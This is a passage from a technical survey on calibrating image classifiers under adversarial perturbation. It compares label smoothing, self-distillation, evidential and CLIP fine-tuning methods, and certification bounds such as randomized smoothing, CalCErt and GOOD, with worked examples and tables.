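Developers usually choose the temperature T on clean validation images, which gives the result in the last row of the table. A temperature between the best values for clean and attacked inputs leaves the model underconfident on clean inputs and overconfident on attacked ones.

In this example, neither a more flexible correction, such as the separate temperature for each input that Joy and colleagues propose, nor any change to the training could calibrate the model on both clean and attacked inputs. Class +1 makes up 88% of the clean inputs at x = 1, but only 73% of the attacked inputs that end up there. The model receives x = 1 in both cases, so it has to give both the same confidence. If an attacker alters half of all inputs, the best confidence at x = 1 is 80%, which is too low for the clean inputs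 and too high for the attacked ones.

Calibration on both clean and attacked images is more feasible with real images. A perturbation may leave traces that a network can respond to with lower confidence, as CCAT trains it to do. A more robust network also loses less accuracy under attack, so confidence that matches its accuracy on clean images is closer to its accuracy on attacked ones.

Improving calibration on clean images conflicts less with calibration on corrupted or attacked images when the network's confidence is off in the same direction on both. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a standard CIFAR-100 network from 6.1% to 4.3% on clean images and from 18.2% to 14.0% on corrupted ones. Standard networks are usually overconfident on both, so lowering their confidence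 improves calibration on both. Most robust networks are underconfident on clean images and need a temperature below 1, which also raises their confidence under attack.

### Label smoothing inside adversarial training

Adversarial training normally sets the target probability of an attacked image's correct class to 100%. Label smoothing lowers this target, for example to 91% with α = 0.1 and ten classes. The attack and the rest of the training can stay the same.

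Label smoothing lowers a network's confidence, which helps if the network is memorizing its attacked training images but worsens calibration if it is already underconfident. In the two-class example, smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers the confidence at x = 1 from 73% to 71%, when the calibrated confidence on clean inputs is 88%.

According to Wu and colleagues, earlier work found that mild smoothing can improve both robust accuracy and calibration. They warn that heavy smoothing weakens a network's ability to tell classes apart and can hide its weaknesses from gradient-based attacks. Another limitation of fixed smoothing is that it treats every image alike, so a clear photograph of a truck gets the same target as a blurred one.

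### More smoothing for easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues looked for a better way to decide which labels to soften. For each test image, they used an attack by Carlini and Wagner to find a small l2 perturbation that changes a standard network's prediction. They sorted the images by perturbation length and divided them into ten equal groups.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, accuracy and confidence both rose as the groups of images became harder to attack. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally largest for easily attacked images. On ImageNet, though, the most easily attacked group was relatively well calibrated, and Qin and colleagues suspect this is because the larger training set reduced overfitting.

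Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because overconfidence can't exceed the error rate and a standard network makes few errors on images far from its decision boundary. The groups that were hardest to attack were therefore bound to have a small ECE.

Their method, AR-AdaLS (adversarial robustness based adaptive label smoothing), divides the training images into groups in the same way and gives each group its own target for the correct class. After every epoch, it updates that target using the matching group of validation images:

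new target = old target − a · (validation confidence − validation accuracy)

The constant a sets the step size. If a group has 85% confidence and 75% accuracy, and a is 0.1, its target falls by one percentage point. The wrong classes share the remainder equally.

The table shows the ECE on clean images for networks with the same architecture. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels.

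| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| Ordinary, with temperature scaling | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Label smoothing | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Mixup | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| CCAT | 2.4% | 8.0% |
| AR-AdaLS | 0.6% | 2.3% |

CCAT was worse calibrated than ordinary training on CIFAR-100.

AR-AdaLS helped more on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, it lowered the ECE of a smaller network from 16.7% to 6.4%, while label smoothing reached 10.1%. On corrupted ImageNet images, it lowered the ECE from 10.7% to 6.9%, but averaging the predictions of five ordinary networks reached 4.2%. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, temperature scaling reached 14.0%, about as good as the 14.2% from the version of AR-AdaLS that sorts the images only once, before training. Repeating the attacks during training lowered AR-AdaLS's ECE to 13.2% but took much more computation.

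AR-AdaLS uses attacks only to sort images and trains the network on clean ones, so there is little reason to expect the network to withstand a strong attack. Qin and colleagues' main results do not include accuracy under attack.

Combining AR-AdaLS with adversarial training would not automatically fix underconfidence. The method caps the target at 100%, which is already the target in ordinary training. If a robust network is underconfident on clean validation images in every group, the targets are already at the cap and the update cannot raise them. Using attacked validation images could correct overconfidence under attack, but the lower targets would probably make clean predictions even less confident.

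### Annealed self-distillation

Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), by Wu and colleagues, trains on attacked images. It takes soft labels from a teacher, a copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the network's weights during training. Self-Guided Label Refinement is similar but averages predictions instead of weights.

The teacher classifies the clean image, and ADR divides the teacher's logits by a temperature τ to get probabilities. The label for the attacked image is then

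label = λ′ · (teacher's probabilities) + (1 − λ′) · (one-hot label)

λ′ = λ − (teacher's highest probability − teacher's probability for the correct class)

ADR limits λ′ to values between 0 and 1, and the correct class always keeps the highest target. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the picture shows a cat. If the teacher's highest probability is 60% for "cat", the new target for "cat" is 0.8 × 60% + 20% = 68%. If the teacher instead gives 50% to "dog" and 30% to "cat", λ′ drops to 0.6, and the targets are 58% for "cat" and 30% for "dog".

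On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 and τ falls from 2.5 to 2 during training, so the network relies more and more on the teacher. Under AutoAttack, ADR raised the best robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 48.8% to 50.4%, with almost no change in clean accuracy. The gain was smaller when training already included weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation (50.7% to 51.2%). Adding ADR to TRADES with both techniques lowered robust accuracy from 51.3% to 50.6%.

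Wu and colleagues describe ADR's labels as well calibrated, but judge the method mainly by accuracy. Its settings make underconfidence likely. If the teacher assigns 80% probability to the correct class and divides the rest equally among the other nine, τ = 2 reduces the 80% to 40%, and with λ = 0.95 the new target is only 43%. If the network learned this target exactly and the teacher came to match the network, the next target would be lower still, and repeated updates would approach about 18%. Real training need not go that far, because a network doesn't fit its targets exactly and ADR reaches these settings only at the end. Still, the calculation shows that softer labels are not necessarily calibrated. Temperature scaling could raise the confidence again, but the same conflict between clean and attacked images would arise.

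### A calibration loss on attacked images

Tomani and Buettner (2020), in *Towards Trustworthy Predictions from Deep Neural Networks with Fast Adversarial Calibration*, penalise miscalibration directly. They wanted confidence to remain reliable when the data gradually change, and cite earlier work in which temperature scaling left networks badly overconfident on such data. Their method, FALCON, minimises

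L(x, y) + λ₁ · L_entropy + λ₂ · L_calibration

The first two terms apply to clean images. L_entropy is the sum of −(1/K) · log pⱼ over all the wrong classes j, so it grows when the network gives a wrong class almost no probability. Together, the two terms amount to label smoothing. With ten classes and λ₁ = 0.1, their sum is lowest when the network gives the correct class a probability of 91.7% and every other class 0.9%, almost the same as the targets in label smoothing with α = 0.1.

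L_calibration applies to images attacked with the fast gradient sign method, at a perturbation size that varies at random between batches. FALCON sorts the predictions for a batch into ten bins by confidence and computes

L_calibration = √( Σᵢ (accuracy of image i's bin − confidence on image i)² )

If a classifier is 85% confident in its prediction for an image and 60% of the predictions in that image's bin are correct, the difference is 25 percentage points. Training reduces this difference by lowering the confidence on that image. Bin accuracy jumps when a prediction changes and is otherwise constant, so it provides no useful gradient. The loss term therefore acts on confidence and doesn't reward correct predictions on attacked images.

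Tomani and Buettner tested the method on images altered in ways the network had not seen in training. The table gives the mean ECE over nine kinds of alteration, each at ten strengths. Evidential deep learning is an existing method in which the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network with dropout | 24.3% | 32.9% | 87.2% |
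| Five networks averaged | 24.2% | 17.8% | 86.8% |
| Evidential deep learning | 10.2% | 13.7% | 87.0% |
| FALCON | 8.2% | 12.7% | 86.6% |

FALCON was much better calibrated than the standard network, though slightly less accurate. It was only slightly better calibrated than evidential deep learning, but it avoided that method's underconfidence on clean MNIST images.

These results do not show that FALCON withstands attacks. FALCON uses attacked images as examples of difficult inputs, and a network can score fairly well on the calibration term by being wrong with low confidence. A defence would need an additional loss that rewards correct answers under attack.

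### What a Dirichlet output adds

A softmax output is one probability for each class. It can be the same whether the network was trained on many ambiguous pictures of a certain kind or on almost none of that kind. Evidential methods are meant to express this difference with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities.

For each class k, the network outputs a positive number αₖ, called a concentration parameter. The sum of these parameters, S, is the strength of the distribution, and the mean probability of class k is αₖ / S. Usually αₖ is 1 plus the "evidence" for class k, so a network with no evidence gives every class the same probability.

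Take two outputs for cat, dog and frog:

| Concentrations | Mean probabilities | Strength S | Standard deviation of the probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 4 | 22 points |
| 200, 100, 100 | 50%, 25%, 25% | 400 | 2.5 points |

Both outputs have 50% confidence. Under the distribution with S = 4, the probability of "cat" could be far above or below 50%, while under the one with S = 400 it is almost certainly close to 50%.

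### EV-AT

Evidential Adversarial Training (EV-AT), which Sournac and colleagues proposed alongside their benchmark, combines this output with a TRADES-like loss:

L_evidence(α, y) + β · D(log α, log α′)

Here α and α′ are the concentrations for the clean and attacked images. L_evidence fits the label of the clean image and penalises evidence for wrong classes. D is the modified Kullback–Leibler divergence from IKL-AT, and the attack searches for the perturbation that maximises D.

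EV-AT compares the logarithms of the concentrations α because their softmax gives the mean probabilities. They work like logits, but adding the same amount to all of them also changes the strength S. For example, adding 4.6 to each turns the concentrations 2, 1 and 1 into about 200, 100 and 100. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no log-concentration moves by more than ρ, S changes by at most a factor of exp(ρ) and each class probability by at most a factor of exp(2ρ). For ρ = 0.1, these factors are about 1.11 and 1.22. Training only reduces the changes that its attacks find, so it does not guarantee any particular ρ.

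With the larger network on CIFAR-10, EV-AT's accuracy averaged over clean images, AutoAttack and four kinds of augmentation was 71.84%. TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which had the best overall trade-off among the older methods, reached 70.29%. EV-AT's AUGRC was 6.52%, against 7.68%. The results with basic augmentation show where the improvement comes from:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, AutoAttack | Average AUGRC | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack |
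|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 7.56% | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 7.42% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 7.38% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 6.45% | 0.86 | 0.97 |

EV-AT is nearly as robust as the best newer methods. It ranks its answers about as well as plain adversarial training does, so its lower AUGRC comes from higher accuracy. Plain adversarial training had a slightly higher AUROC than EV-AT with Cutout, but not with AutoAugment.

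The size of EV-AT's advantage over TRADES with AWP depends on the attack. With Cutout, EV-AT's AUGRC under AutoAttack was 10.4%, compared with 11.2% for TRADES with AWP. Under 100-step PGD, with entropy as the rejection score for every method, the values were 13.1% and 13.4%.

Sournac and colleagues also changed one component of EV-AT at a time, using AugMix:

| Change to EV-AT | Average accuracy | Average AUGRC |
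|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 6.7% |
| Cross-entropy instead of the evidence loss | 69.6% | 7.9% |
| No AWP | 68.5% | 8.2% |
| No alignment of clean and attacked outputs | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Alignment of α instead of log α | 67.3% | 10.3% |
| Alignment of mean probabilities | 64.6% | 10.4% |
| Ordinary Kullback–Leibler divergence | 70.6% | 7.6% |
| Attack that maximises cross-entropy | 71.3% | 6.4% |

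Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) matters as much to EV-AT as the Dirichlet output does. Plain adversarial training with the same augmentation had an AUGRC of 7.9%, and EV-AT without AWP was slightly worse.

Two of the failures are less informative than they look. Without alignment, accuracy on clean images was 39%, far below what ordinary training achieves, so something besides the missing alignment must have gone wrong in that run. Aligning mean probabilities gave 91.7% clean accuracy and 37.6% under AutoAttack, which suggests the alignment was too weak. A larger β might have restored some robustness.

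The benefit extends beyond CIFAR-10. With a smaller network on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, EV-AT had higher average accuracy than IKL-AT (36.6% versus 34.8%) and lower AUGRC (24.3% versus 25.9%). Neither average accuracy nor AUGRC measures calibration.

### UCAT for CLIP

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify images without training on the specific classes. It converts the image and a text for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", into vectors, and picks the class whose text vector is closest in direction to the image vector.

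Attacks with perturbations of up to 1/255 lowered both CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its predictions on most of the 16 datasets tested, so its predictions became more confident but less often correct. A warning system that flags only low-confidence predictions would therefore miss many of these attacks.

Their method, Uncertainty-Calibrated Adversarial fine-Tuning (UCAT), further trains CLIP's image component on attacked images and leaves the text component unchanged. It turns the similarity cₖ between an image and the text for class k, which lies between −1 and 1, into a concentration:

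αₖ = exp( (cₖ + 1) / 0.07 )

The loss is

L(x′, y) + λ · KL( Dir(α′) ‖ Dir(α) )

where x′ is the attacked image, and α′ and α are the concentrations for the attacked and clean image. The first term trains for the correct answer under attack. The second keeps the whole Dirichlet distribution close to the clean one, including the relations between similar classes such as wolf and dog.

The table shows average accuracy over the 16 datasets after fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet with perturbations of up to 1/255. TeCoA and TGA-ZSR are earlier fine-tuning methods, and TeCoA uses only the first term of the loss.

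| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 64.5% | 0.5% |
| TeCoA | 43.8% | 28.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 49.9% | 30.5% |
| UCAT | 54.2% | 30.6% |

UCAT's main advantage is that it preserves more clean accuracy. Aligning softmax probabilities instead of Dirichlet distributions gave only 45.0% clean and 29.1% robust accuracy. Reversing the direction of the divergence lowered these figures to 36.7% and 24.4%.

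UCAT did badly on satellite images, with 2.3% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 11.4% for TeCoA. It also scored lower on tissue images, at 29.5% compared with 46.8%, but that dataset has only two classes, so a model that always gives the same answer can get about half right. Lu and colleagues suggest that the original CLIP is less reliable on these unusual kinds of image, which leaves their method with less to preserve.

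The UCAT paper tested calibration by fine-tuning CLIP with perturbations of up to 2/255 and measuring the expected calibration error (ECE) under AutoAttack at the same limit. UCAT had a lower ECE than the earlier methods and the highest robust accuracy. But that accuracy averaged only 21%, and with so many errors, a low ECE may mainly reflect low confidence. The fine-tuned model was also less certain than the original CLIP on clean images. Determining whether it was underconfident there requires its ECE on clean images and the direction of the error, which a test under attack can't show.

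### Does the evidence measure real uncertainty?

Sournac and colleagues acknowledge a theoretical objection to evidential methods. A good loss for class probabilities is lowest on average when the network outputs the true probabilities. Recent theory indicates that no loss has the corresponding property for distributions over probabilities, so the strength S need not reflect the network's epistemic uncertainty.

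Suppose that half the pictures of a certain kind show cats, a quarter show dogs and a quarter show frogs. If the loss is −log(α_y / S), where α_y is the concentration of the correct class, the two outputs for cat, dog and frog have the same average loss, 1.04. Training on the labels therefore doesn't favor either strength.

Another common loss averages −log p over the Dirichlet distribution. It is 1.33 for the output with S = 4 and 1.04 for the one with S = 400. If the mean probabilities are right, more evidence always lowers this loss, however many such pictures the network has seen. Only the additional penalty on evidence limits S, so S partly depends on how strong a penalty the developer chose. Sournac and colleagues give the first loss in their main text but list the second in their training settings.

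UCAT's concentrations are even harder to read as amounts of evidence. A class whose text has zero similarity to the image still gets a concentration of exp(1/0.07), or about 1.6 million. To get usable values for measuring uncertainty, Lu and colleagues apply a further function and change CLIP's temperature. This can reverse the order of the images when the values are summed over classes, although they argue that the order is unaffected. For example, scores of 4 and 0 have a smaller sum than scores of 2.5 and 2.5, but the sum of their exponentials is larger (56 against 24).

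The objection doesn't invalidate EV-AT's results, because the method's mean probabilities can rank answers well even if S is meaningless. Sournac and colleagues define their rejection score as the entropy of those means, which does not depend on S. Switching every method to entropy raised EV-AT's clean AUGRC with Cutout from 2.6% to 2.9%, so their main figures apparently use a slightly different score. EV-AT still had the best average over clean images and 100-step PGD.

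### What each method was tested on

The methods are difficult to compare because their developers measured different things:

| Method | Use of attacked images in training | Main measures | Main test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AdaLS | Sorting images by how easy they are to attack | ECE | Clean and corrupted images |
| ADR | Learning soft labels | Accuracy | Clean images and AutoAttack |
| FALCON | Matching confidence to accuracy | ECE | Images altered in unfamiliar ways |
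| EV-AT | Keeping outputs stable | Accuracy, AUGRC, AUROC | Clean and corrupted images, PGD and AutoAttack |
| UCAT | Learning correct answers and keeping outputs stable | Accuracy, ECE | Clean images and several attacks, with ECE under AutoAttack |

AR-AdaLS and FALCON have the strongest evidence for calibration, but neither trains the classifier to answer correctly under attack. ADR and EV-AT improve robust accuracy, but their main results don't show whether predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. UCAT comes closest to testing both, though only for CLIP and with perturbations at most a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

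Of the five methods, EV-AT has the best evidence for developers who need robustness and want to reject doubtful answers. If they also need the confidence to be a usable probability, they can apply temperature scaling to EV-AT's mean probabilities, but they first have to decide whether to calibrate for clean inputs, attacked inputs or the mix they expect.

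## What can be proved about confidence under perturbation?

For some classifiers, researchers can prove that no perturbation up to a given size will push the confidence outside a certain range. An ordinary adversarially trained network comes with no such proof and has only been tested against particular attacks. Most methods that provide proofs therefore change the classifier, either by averaging its output over random noise or by using a network simple enough to analyse layer by layer. The proofs are much stronger for a single input than for calibration, which depends on many predictions at once.

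### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn any classifier that accurately classifies noisy images into one that is certifiably robust. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and runs the original classifier on each copy. The new, smoothed classifier predicts the most common answer.

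Suppose the top class wins a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the runner-up a share p₂. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every perturbation with an l2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since p₂ is at most 1 − p₁, the simpler radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁) is always valid. With σ = 0.25 and p₁ = 0.9, this radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

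The proof is based on the easiest classifier to attack among all those with the same vote share, which has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the perturbation. If 90% of the copies lie on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the image, and the attacker has to move the image that far before half the copies are on the wrong side. No other classifier with the same share loses votes faster, so this radius holds for all of them. Vote shares alone can't prove a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier fails just beyond this one.

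Cohen and colleagues estimate the vote shares of a deep network because computing them exactly is infeasible. They use 100 noisy copies of the image to pick the likely top class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on its share. The chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1% per image. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics card. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 are classified as the top class, the lower bound on p₁ is only 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 99.993%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ.

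On ImageNet, the best choice of σ for each radius gave these results:

| l2 radius | σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise gives larger radii but lowers accuracy. The certificates also work better against l2 attacks than l-infinity ones. The l2 radius would have to be about 1.7 to cover the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

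The certificate guarantees the winning class but not the size of its majority, so it does not rule out underconfidence attacks. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker within the radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and their faster prediction procedure, which uses fewer copies, will then often abstain.

### Certifying the confidence itself

A vote also discards information, since a noisy copy with 51% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, average the softmax probabilities of the noisy copies instead. If the average for the predicted class is p, its value after any perturbation of l2 length at most R lies between

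Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ )

With p = 90% and R = σ, these limits are 61% and 99%. Because 61% is more than half, the predicted class cannot change. The next table shows how the lower limit depends on the starting confidence.

| Average confidence | Lower limit, R = 0.5σ | Lower limit, R = σ | Lower limit, R = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 51% | 32% | 7% |
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% |

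These limits can be very pessimistic because they assume the worst possible arrangement of scores, with 100% confidence on some noisy copies and 0% on the rest. In an extreme example from Kumar and colleagues, every noisy copy gets exactly 55%. No perturbation can then lower the average, but the average alone yields only a very small radius.

Their tighter bound uses the whole distribution of scores. Let qⱼ be the share of noisy copies with a score of at least sⱼ, for a rising series of levels s₁, s₂ and so on, with s₀ = 0. The average after the perturbation is then at least

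Σⱼ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) · Φ( Φ⁻¹(qⱼ) − R/σ )

Suppose half the copies score 80% and half score 100%, so the average is again 90%. For R = σ, the lower limit is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × Φ(−1), or 83%, because all copies score at least 80% and half score 100%. The average alone gives a lower limit of 61%. With 100,000 copies, allowing for sampling error lowers the two limits to about 78% and 60%.

Kumar and colleagues tested both bounds on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained. For a given confidence threshold, the distribution-based bound certified noticeably more images at a radius of 0.25. On CIFAR-10 it usually certified more even when they gave the simpler bound the best possible estimate of the average. They also found that the radius from the vote was a poor guide to confidence, since many ImageNet images had a large radius and a low score.

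The bound is computed from the same noisy copies as an ordinary smoothing certificate, so it adds little computation. It holds for any base network. Kumar and colleagues warn that it does not show whether the confidence is well calibrated. A proof that confidence stays above 80% is of little use if predictions with that confidence are correct only half the time.

### How far can an attacker move the calibration error?

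In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) study worst-case calibration over a whole set of predictions. They first tested how much a 100-step PGD attack can worsen calibration without changing any predicted class. The table gives the calibration error, measured with bins of equal numbers of predictions. The attacks allow l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

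| Network | No attack | Attack lowers confidence | Attack raises confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.1% | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 20.7% | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet, standard | 3.70% | 25.17% | 23.72% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 9.03% | 13.54% | 0.91% |

When the attack lowered confidence, the calibration error of the adversarially trained networks changed less than that of the standard ones, but it was larger to begin with. Raising confidence almost eliminated the robust ImageNet network's error, as one would expect if it was underconfident. Another attack, similar to the maximum miscalibration attack of Obadinma and colleagues, raised the error of the standard ImageNet network to 47.2% and that of the robust one to only 11.6%.

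Emde and colleagues start from smoothed classifiers to find limits that hold for every attack. For each image, they assume one certificate that the prediction stays the same within the chosen radius and another that the confidence stays between a lower limit l and an upper limit u.

This makes the worst Brier score easy to find. They use a version that considers only the predicted class and averages (c − z)², where z is the confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The attacker can't change c, so the worst case gives every right answer its lowest confidence and every wrong one its highest:

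worst Brier score = (1/N) · [ Σ over right answers (1 − lₙ)² + Σ over wrong answers uₙ² ]

This is the exact maximum for the given ranges, and it takes almost no time to compute. At a radius of 0.25 on ImageNet, the score roughly doubled for lightly smoothed models and rose by less than 50% for heavily smoothed ones.

### Why the expected calibration error is harder

Giving each correct prediction its lowest possible confidence and each wrong prediction its highest produces the worst Brier score, but not always the worst ECE, because opposite errors cancel within a bin. For example, suppose there are three equal-width bins and two predictions, a correct one whose confidence can be anywhere from 60% to 90% and a wrong one whose confidence can be anywhere from 40% to 65%. The Brier score is worst when the correct prediction is at 60% and the wrong one at 65%. Both then fall in the middle bin,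 where mean confidence is 62.5% and accuracy is 50%, so the ECE is 12.5 points.

If the attacker instead raises confidence in the correct prediction to 67%, that prediction moves into the top bin. The errors no longer cancel, so the ECE almost quadruples to (33 + 65)/2, or 49 points.

Finding the worst case therefore means choosing both a confidence and a bin for every prediction. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are continuous and others are whole numbers. Each prediction has a yes-or-no variable for each bin and must go into exactly one bin. Its confidence must lie inside both its certified range and that bin. The program takes the absolute difference between total correctness and total confidence in each bin, and maximises the sum of these differences.

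They solve it with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which alternates between updating the bin choices and the confidences while gradually enforcing the constraints. It took less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins. ADMM found larger errors than the alternatives they tried, in some cases by about 20 points.

ADMM may not find the true maximum for such a problem. It returns the ECE of one permitted set of confidences, so the worst case over the certified ranges is at least that high. Emde and colleagues therefore call the result the *approximate* certified calibration error. The result also doesn't show that an attack can cause this much error, because the certified ranges may be wider than any real perturbation can achieve.

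The ECE cannot exceed the square root of the worst Brier score, although this bound is loose. However the predictions are binned, the ECE is at most the average of |c − z|, which is at most the square root of the average of (c − z)². For one of the CIFAR-10 models that Emde and colleagues tested at a radius of 1, the worst Brier score is 0.465, so the ECE can be at most 68%. The highest ECE found with ADMM is 65%, which leaves little room for a worse case. For another model at a radius of 0.05, the bound is 30% and the ADMM estimate is 11%, so the true worst case could be much higher than the estimate.

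These figures cover only images whose predictions have a certificate at the chosen radius. At a radius of 1, the most accurate CIFAR-10 models were certifiably correct on 35% to 38% of the test set. An operator would have no guarantee for images without a certificate, and an attacker would choose those.

The limits also apply to the ECE measured on one finite test set. Estimating the true calibration error from that measurement is hard even without an attacker. The method in *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) needs about ten million examples to estimate the error with a precision of about 2 percentage points.

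### Training against calibration attacks

Emde and colleagues also train on perturbations that maximise miscalibration, a method they call adversarial calibration training. They take a smoothed classifier that has already had adversarial training and train it for ten more epochs on perturbations that maximise either the Brier score or the approximate worst-case ECE. The table shows the approximate worst-case ECE for the best-calibrated CIFAR-10 models among those with nearly the highest certified accuracy.

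| Training | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.9% | 27.8% | 49.3% | 56.4% |
| Ten more epochs of the same | 10.0% | 27.2% | 42.7% | 51.7% |
| Ten epochs against the Brier score | 10.0% | 27.1% | 41.3% | 52.1% |
| Ten epochs against the ECE | 10.1% | 27.2% | 42.2% | 47.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the extra epochs. Training against the ECE clearly beats additional ordinary training only at a radius of 1. The method did better on SVHN, where training against the ECE at a radius of 1 lowered the figure from 60.2% to 49.7%. Training against the Brier score raised it slightly, so the extra epochs are unlikely to explain the drop. On ImageNet, the gain was only one or two points.

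A worst case of 47% would still be useless to a hospital that needs to know what 80% confidence means. Computation is a smaller obstacle, since the attack on the ECE made training only about 3% slower than ordinary adversarial training of smoothed classifiers. That training already takes a lot of computation because it needs several noisy copies of each input at every step.

### CalCErt and estimated Lipschitz constants

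Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to avoid smoothing and retraining altogether. Their method takes any differentiable classifier and limits the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin separately, for l2 perturbations of length up to R:

gap under attack ≤ gap on clean images + sampling error + L · R

The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast confidence can change as the input changes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sampling error of √( ln(2/0.05) / 2m ) for m images. For a bin with 100 images, a clean gap of 5 points, L = 1 and R = 0.1, the bound is 5 + 13.6 + 10, or about 29 points.

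Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the gradient of the confidence at the clean images, taking the largest value in the bin. The gradient can be larger at nearby points, so the bound is not a certificate, as it would be if L limited the rate of change everywhere within R.

A logistic model with one input shows how badly an estimate based on the local gradient can fail. With a slope of 20, the model's confidence at x = 0.5 is 99.995%, and the gradient there is only 0.0009. Multiplying that gradient by a radius of R = 0.4 gives an estimated change of at most 0.04 percentage points, but moving to x = 0.1 lowers confidence to 88%, a drop of 12 points. The model's maximum gradient is 20/4, or 5, which would allow a change of 200 points and so prove nothing. Highly confident networks would get the most misleading estimates because their gradients vanish, which also misleads attacks.

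The accuracy term is also incomplete, because Hoeffding's inequality covers the error from a small sample but not a fall in accuracy caused by the attack. If L were valid, this would not matter in bins above 50%, because the method considers only images whose confidence stays inside the bin, and a class that keeps more than half the probability remains the prediction. In lower bins, the prediction can change while the confidence stays inside the bin, and the bound does not account for this.

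The experiments confirm that the bound is an estimate. Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 sets of medical images with R = 0.1, using random noise and four gradient-based attacks. When the test and calibration images came from the same source, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers. On three datasets with a mismatch between the two, it held much less often, in 23% to 57% of bins for a ResNet-18. A real certificate should hold however strong the attack is. These attacks were mostly designed to change the classifier's answer, and one designed to disrupt calibration might break the bound more often.

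CalCErt is still a warning tool that takes little compute, since it needs only one gradient per calibration image. Simpler bounds, set to the calibration error measured on noisy or attacked images, held in fewer than half the bins. Fillioux and colleagues describe their work as an exploratory first step and acknowledge that they approximate L, but "certified" is still too strong a word for the result.

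### Proved ceilings for unfamiliar inputs

More has been proved about out-of-distribution inputs, because there the network only needs to have low confidence. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove upper bounds on confidence that hold throughout an l-infinity ball around an out-of-distribution image. Outlier exposure and ACET also train for low confidence on these images, but without a proven bound.

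GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) relies on interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take and computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its value lies between 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1 and 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. After a ReLU function, the range is 0 to 0.9. The true value is always inside the range, but the ranges can become far too wide in deep networks because different units may not reach their extremes on the same input.

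At the last layer, the calculation limits how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class j. Calling this limit uₖⱼ, with uₖₖ = 0, the confidence is at most

max over k of 1 / Σⱼ exp(−uₖⱼ)

If no logit can exceed another by more than 1, a ten-class network's confidence is at most 1/(1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. GOOD trains the network to keep the upper bounds on these logit differences small around outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that a CIFAR-10 network's confidence on one picture of a chimpanzee stays below 22.7% under every perturbation of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

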